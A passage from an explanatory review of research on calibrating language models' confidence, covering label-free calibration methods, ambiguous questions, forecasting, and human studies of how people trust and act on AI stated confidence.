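A better judge saves far more human grading. If it disagreed with people on only 16 of the 400 answers, wrongly approving 12 and wrongly rejecting 4, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 2.1 points. Reaching that precision without a judge would take about 1,500 human grades. A poor judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, so the method is safe even when nobody knows how good the judge is.

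The same correction works for calibration if it is applied separately to each confidence band. It corrects only averages and doesn't show which of the 10,000 grades are wrong. It also requires the human grades to be right and the 400 answers to be a random sample. If people grade only the answers that are easy to check, the correction will be too small where the judge makes the most mistakes.

### Calibration without labels

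Some methods use no checked answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that this can't work without some further assumption, so each method needs a substitute for those answers.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses the model's agreement with itself in place of an answer key. The method runs the model twice on each question and records whether the two answers match. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but the match rate over many questions with similar raw confidence is informative. If the second answer matches on 62 of 100 questions where the model's token probabilities average 0.95, the method maps 0.95 to 0.62. Isotonic regression fits this map, just as it would with checked answers, and new questions then need only one run.

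They tested 36 pairings of model and question set, with nine open-weight reasoning models:

| | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by agreement | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.647 |
| Probe trained on agreement, then corrected | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.708 |
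| Agreement over 100 runs | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |
| Probe and correction using checked answers | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |

In mathematics, the label-free correction came close to the one that used checked answers. It assumes that, among answers with the same corrected confidence, the rate of agreement equals the rate of right answers. The assumption fails when a model repeats the same mistake, which may explain the larger errors on the questions about science and general facts, where even agreement over 100 runs had an ECE of 0.144. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same objection to most current methods of estimating uncertainty.

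How well the correction works also depends on the mix of questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it to token probabilities on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to another, the average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 with no correction. The version with a probe did better, at 0.095.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a weaker model is calibrated. In its example, a strong model forecasts whether an investment will double in value. It gives a 10% chance in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. A weaker model, known to be calibrated, gives 50% every time. Half of the investments must therefore double, so the strong model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest change that removes the contradiction, measured by squared distance, adds 10 percentage points to both forecasts, giving 20%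 and 80%.

This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two groups are, as long as they average 50%. With true rates of a and b,

½[(0.1 − a)² − (0.2 − a)²] + ½[(0.7 − b)² − (0.8 − b)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09 = 0.01,

because a + b = 1. The method guarantees an improvement but not good calibration. If the true rate is 50% in both groups, forecasts of 20% and 80% are still 30 points off. It also can't help when the two models don't contradict each other.

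For language models, Kong and colleagues used the base model as the calibrated reference and its further-trained version as the strong one. This reduced ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice tests across three families of 8-billion-parameter models. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same assumption, but the base model reads the finished answer, and the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens serve as the confidence. The paper reports an ECE 42.9% lower on average than the best methods that also used no labels.

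The assumption is reasonable for short answers, on which base models are usually well calibrated. It is doubtful for reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues tested confidence derived from base models and found it poorly calibrated. Developers of frontier models also rarely publish the base version, so users usually can't apply the method.

### Several good answers

Agreement comes out too low when a question has several right answers, because the runs spread over them. Statisticians call the spread that belongs to the question aleatoric uncertainty, and the part that comes from the model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. With p* for the right distribution over answers and p for the model's,

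−Σ p* ln p = −Σ p* ln p* + Σ p* ln(p*/p).

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the terms on the right are its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the two parts can't be separated using the model's answers alone. One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. They set p* from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact, which gives 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model that splits its answers evenly between the two names then has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.06. If only Elsa were right, the epistemic uncertainty would be 0.69, even though the model's answers would be the same.

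Tomov and colleagues tested several methods on six small open-weight models. On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy ranked the model's epistemic uncertainty correctly in 73% to 91% of question pairs. On two sets of questions with several right answers, this fell to between 52% and 67%, where 50% is chance. Probes and combinations of different models did little better.

The result is less alarming for someone who needs only one acceptable answer. A model that says Elsa in 99% of runs and Anna in the rest is always right, but this measure gives it an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89, higher than that of the model that guesses wrong half the time. A model does better on this measure by matching Wikipedia's proportions, which few users care about.

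Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, counted any acceptable answer as right and found a smaller loss. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. They withheld the answers that each method marked as most uncertain and measured how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. Stated confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262, although for GPT-4.1 it remained competitive with the other methods. The study included no reasoning models.

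Vague questions caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it with apparent confidence, so uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Sampling more answers doesn't help if every run picks the same reading. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes listing the plausible readings of a question before answering it. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" has a different reading for each sport and league. Listing readings detected ambiguity better than comparing answers did and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. It also shows when the system should ask the user a question instead of lowering its confidence.

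### Forecasts that resolve later

Questions about the future offer a partial test of open-ended judgment. When a model forecasts whether a merger will close by June, no answer key exists yet, so the model can't have memorized it and the judge can't have shared the model's mistake. The model has to weigh incomplete evidence, as it would when writing a memo. In June the answer is known, and one can compute the forecast's Brier score. The forecasts about 100 open conjectures were a test of this kind, and they were about 51 points too high.

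Such tests need many questions. If a model gives 100 events a 70% chance each, the share that happen has a margin of error of 9 points even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Outcomes are often linked, since a single election or interest-rate decision can settle several questions at once. If the 100 events fall into 20 groups of five that always turn out alike, the margin grows to 20 points. By the time enough questions have resolved, the developer may have replaced the model.

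Some errors can be found before the outcome is known. The chance that a merger closes by June can't exceed the chance that it closes by December, and the chances that it does and doesn't close by June must add up to 100%. A model that breaks these rules is miscalibrated somewhere, whatever happens later, though following them doesn't guarantee that its estimates about the merger are accurate.

Forecasting doesn't cover judgments that never resolve. We can check a prediction that a merger will close, but whether the merger was a good idea depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody will observe. Good calibration on the first question is some evidence of good calibration on the second, but calibration often fails to transfer even between much more similar tasks.

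## What do people do with a model's stated confidence?

Accurate confidence helps only if readers respond to it sensibly. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and 100 with 95%. Readers who take these figures at face value will also be calibrated, but readers who feel 95% sure of any answer the model rates above 60% will be overconfident by 12.5 points on average.

Most chatbot users never see a confidence figure. They judge an answer by its wording, its length and what they already believe about AI.

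### Judging an answer by its text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tested how well 301 people could judge whether a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers computed the model's own confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to participants. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now outdated.

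When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Their judgments had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 for all three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the hidden token probabilities. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates had an ECE of about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

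Part of this overestimate comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread them roughly evenly over the models' confidence levels, so people saw more doubtful answers than a random draw would have given them. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so someone with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions explains the weak ranking less easily, because a wide spread of confidence levels should have made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

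In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Trust rose with each step up in stated confidence. It also rose with length, from a bare statement of about 9 words to a full explanation of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The extra text didn't help people spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.57 with the bare statement and 0.54 with long explanations.

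The phrases in that experiment were unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated a connection. They used two cutoffs to divide the model's hidden confidence into three levels, then kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the level. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Participants never used a system with reliable phrases, and people who did might learn to rely on the phrases more.

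Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model better, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because people who knew that an answer was doubtful still didn't know a better one. On the exam questions, where participants also chose their own answers, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

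### Assuming that machines are sure

People also attribute confidence to a machine that has expressed none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments, most of them using a visual task in which an agent picks which of two noisy images contains a faint pattern. Participants watched the agent's choices and guessed how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The researchers sometimes described the agent as a person and sometimes as a machine, but they generated its behavior the same way in both cases.

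| Task and description of the machine | Participants | Confidence attributed to the machine | To the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint patterns, robot with human timing | 113 | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Faint patterns, robot with fast, regular timing | 109 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Faint patterns, "computer algorithm" | 56 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Which country has more people, algorithm | 59 | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face, algorithm | 60 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

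Participants judged faster choices to be more confident, whether a machine or a person made them. The gap between machine and person shrank as participants watched more choices, but it didn't disappear. It was small for general knowledge, and there was no significant difference overall for emotions.

The last experiment tested one explanation, that people think a machine is more confident when they expect it to be more accurate. Its 57 participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. Both algorithms then got 65% right, but participants still attributed more confidence to the first (58.9 versus 55.1). This supports the explanation, but the difference was only about 4 points despite the large initial gap in accuracy, which suggests that expected accuracy may not account for the whole effect.

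Colombatto and Fleming also report that, in a study of 52 people, participants changed their choices more often after advice from an algorithm than after the same kind of advice from a person. But the figures are inconsistent. Converted from log odds, the printed averages imply that people changed their minds in 87% of disagreements with the algorithm and 61% of those with a person, yet the overall rate was 29.5%. The figures would fit better if the analysis had counted how often people kept their original choice, which would mean they followed the algorithm less often than the person.

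None of these agents was a chatbot, and people may interpret speed differently when a machine writes text. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes research suggesting that people may take a longer wait as a sign of a better answer. They could therefore trust a reasoning model more because it paused for a minute, whether or not the extra time improved its answer.

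### When an answer is always available

A reader can also decide not to answer. In a preprint, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that decision in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

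In the first experiment, people working alone declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to the model declined 6%. In a replication with 310 people, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the three later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the last experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it.

| | Declined, alone (%) | Declined, with AI (%) | Right, alone (%) | Right, with AI (%) |
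|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Study 2, payment | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Study 3, no payment | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Study 3, payment with reminders | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Study 4, automatic advice, no payment | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Study 4, automatic advice, payment with reminders | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Across the groups without payment, people got 27.5% right alone and 9.2% with AI. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 alone and 75.9 with AI. Because accuracy was lower with AI, access to the model must have led some people to give up answers they would have got right, rather than only filling gaps in what they knew.

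This design isolates how far people rely on AI advice but doesn't measure how accurate that advice usually is. The scores were low because the study chose questions that the model gets wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all missed the hardest question but were often right on the others. Access to one of those models might have raised participants' accuracy.

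The fall in "I don't know" answers could have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to take its answer over a guess. The results show that people didn't notice when relying on the model stopped working, which is when accurate stated confidence would have been most useful.

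Payment made people more careful, but not careful enough. With the percentages for Study 3, a person working alone lost about half a cent per question on average,

10 × (0.27 − 0.32) = −0.5 cents,

and a person with AI lost 6 cents,

10 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −6 cents.

Declining every question would have cost nothing. The Next Web's article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that payment raised the rate of declining from 3% to 8%, but the 3% comes from the replication, which had no payment. Within Study 3, the rate rose from 2% to 8%.

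Other research finds that people trust advice too little. People who get advice from another person typically move only about a third of the way toward it, even when averaging the two opinions would be more accurate. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) summarizes a study in which people gave too little weight to advisers even after learning how good each one was, and lost the most with the best advisers. People can evidently trust advice too much or too little depending on the setting, so a warning that only lowers trust would help in some cases and do harm in others.

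### Words or numbers

Phrases such as "fairly sure" are easy to read, but readers attach different probabilities to them. Suppose a model uses "fairly sure" for 75% confidence, and half its readers take it to mean 60% while the other half take it to mean 90%. Their average is correct, but every reader is off by 15 points. If they should act only above 80%, half of them will act when they shouldn't. Printing "75%" instead removes this disagreement.

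Stating confidence as a number doesn't settle whether it is high. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference, points out that earlier experiments have treated 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another, so it used the labels high, medium and low instead. But someone still has to decide where "high" begins, and the reader can't see that decision. A number seems better when a mistake would have different consequences for different readers, because each can apply their own threshold, as in the umbrella example. A phrase may be enough when everyone faces the same choice.

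These are arguments rather than measured results. Steyvers and colleagues tested only phrases, and Fregosi and colleagues tested only labels, so neither experiment shows how much a percentage would have changed people's decisions.

### Trials that show people the confidence

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice with a confidence label and could change their answer. The advice came from a script that was right on half the puzzles. The researchers call the script's confidence calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was high for right advice and low for wrong advice. On seven it was the reverse, and on five it was medium.

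Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with "calibrated" labels (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those with reversed labels (0 to 4). When people who started with a wrong answer received correct advice, they mostly accepted it if it was labeled high-confidence and mostly rejected it if it was labeled low-confidence. The labels influenced decisions even though they were nearly uninformative over the whole set, pointing the right way eight times and the wrong way seven.

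The 20-point gain comes from comparing perfect discrimination with perfectly reversed discrimination, so it does not estimate what calibration would achieve. An adviser that is calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong on one in five of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, varied whether people saw the model's uncertainty for single tokens, for relations between parts of the answer, or for the answer as a whole. It reports that marking single tokens made people agree with the AI more, without evidence that they detected errors better. Marking relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the display instead of checking. Both the relation display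 and the single rating for the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers, but that doesn't show they were better calibrated.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two prediction tasks and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. The task had more effect, as it does for models. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of health chatbots and measured how certain people felt about when to rely on one. The experiment didn't check whether people relied on the chatbot at the right times, and a message could make them more certain without improving their decisions.

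### Show it, withhold it or refer it

A confidence figure can improve decisions only if the reader can do something other than accept a doubtful answer. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, so 140 are right. Showing the figures to people who can only accept the answers leaves the total at 140. If an expert has time to check 100 answers and corrects every error she finds, checking at random raises the total to 170, and checking the 50% group raises it to 190. The figures add 20 right answers here, but only because they separate the two groups.

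Withholding doubtful answers, using thresholds like those described earlier, may work better than showing them with a low confidence number. In Study 4, seeing an answer almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. A reader who sees "blue, 30% confident" still sees an answer and may be affected the same way, but this is an inference, because the advice in that study carried no confidence figure. An IBM Think article that includes an interview with Capraro about the findings stresses that the study offers no evidence on whether uncertainty labels or required human review would help. Withholding also removes right answers that a careful reader could have used when the model's confidence in them is wrongly low.

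Referring an answer to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer knows something the model doesn't. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiments ended up with 51% of answers right, compared with 52% for the model alone, so using them as reviewers would not have improved accuracy.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice may also matter. Fregosi and colleagues had people commit to an answer first, and most of those who were initially right kept their answer even against wrong advice labeled high-confidence. The film experiments let people see the advice first, and accuracy fell by two thirds. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to order alone, but asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's would take little effort and be easy to test.
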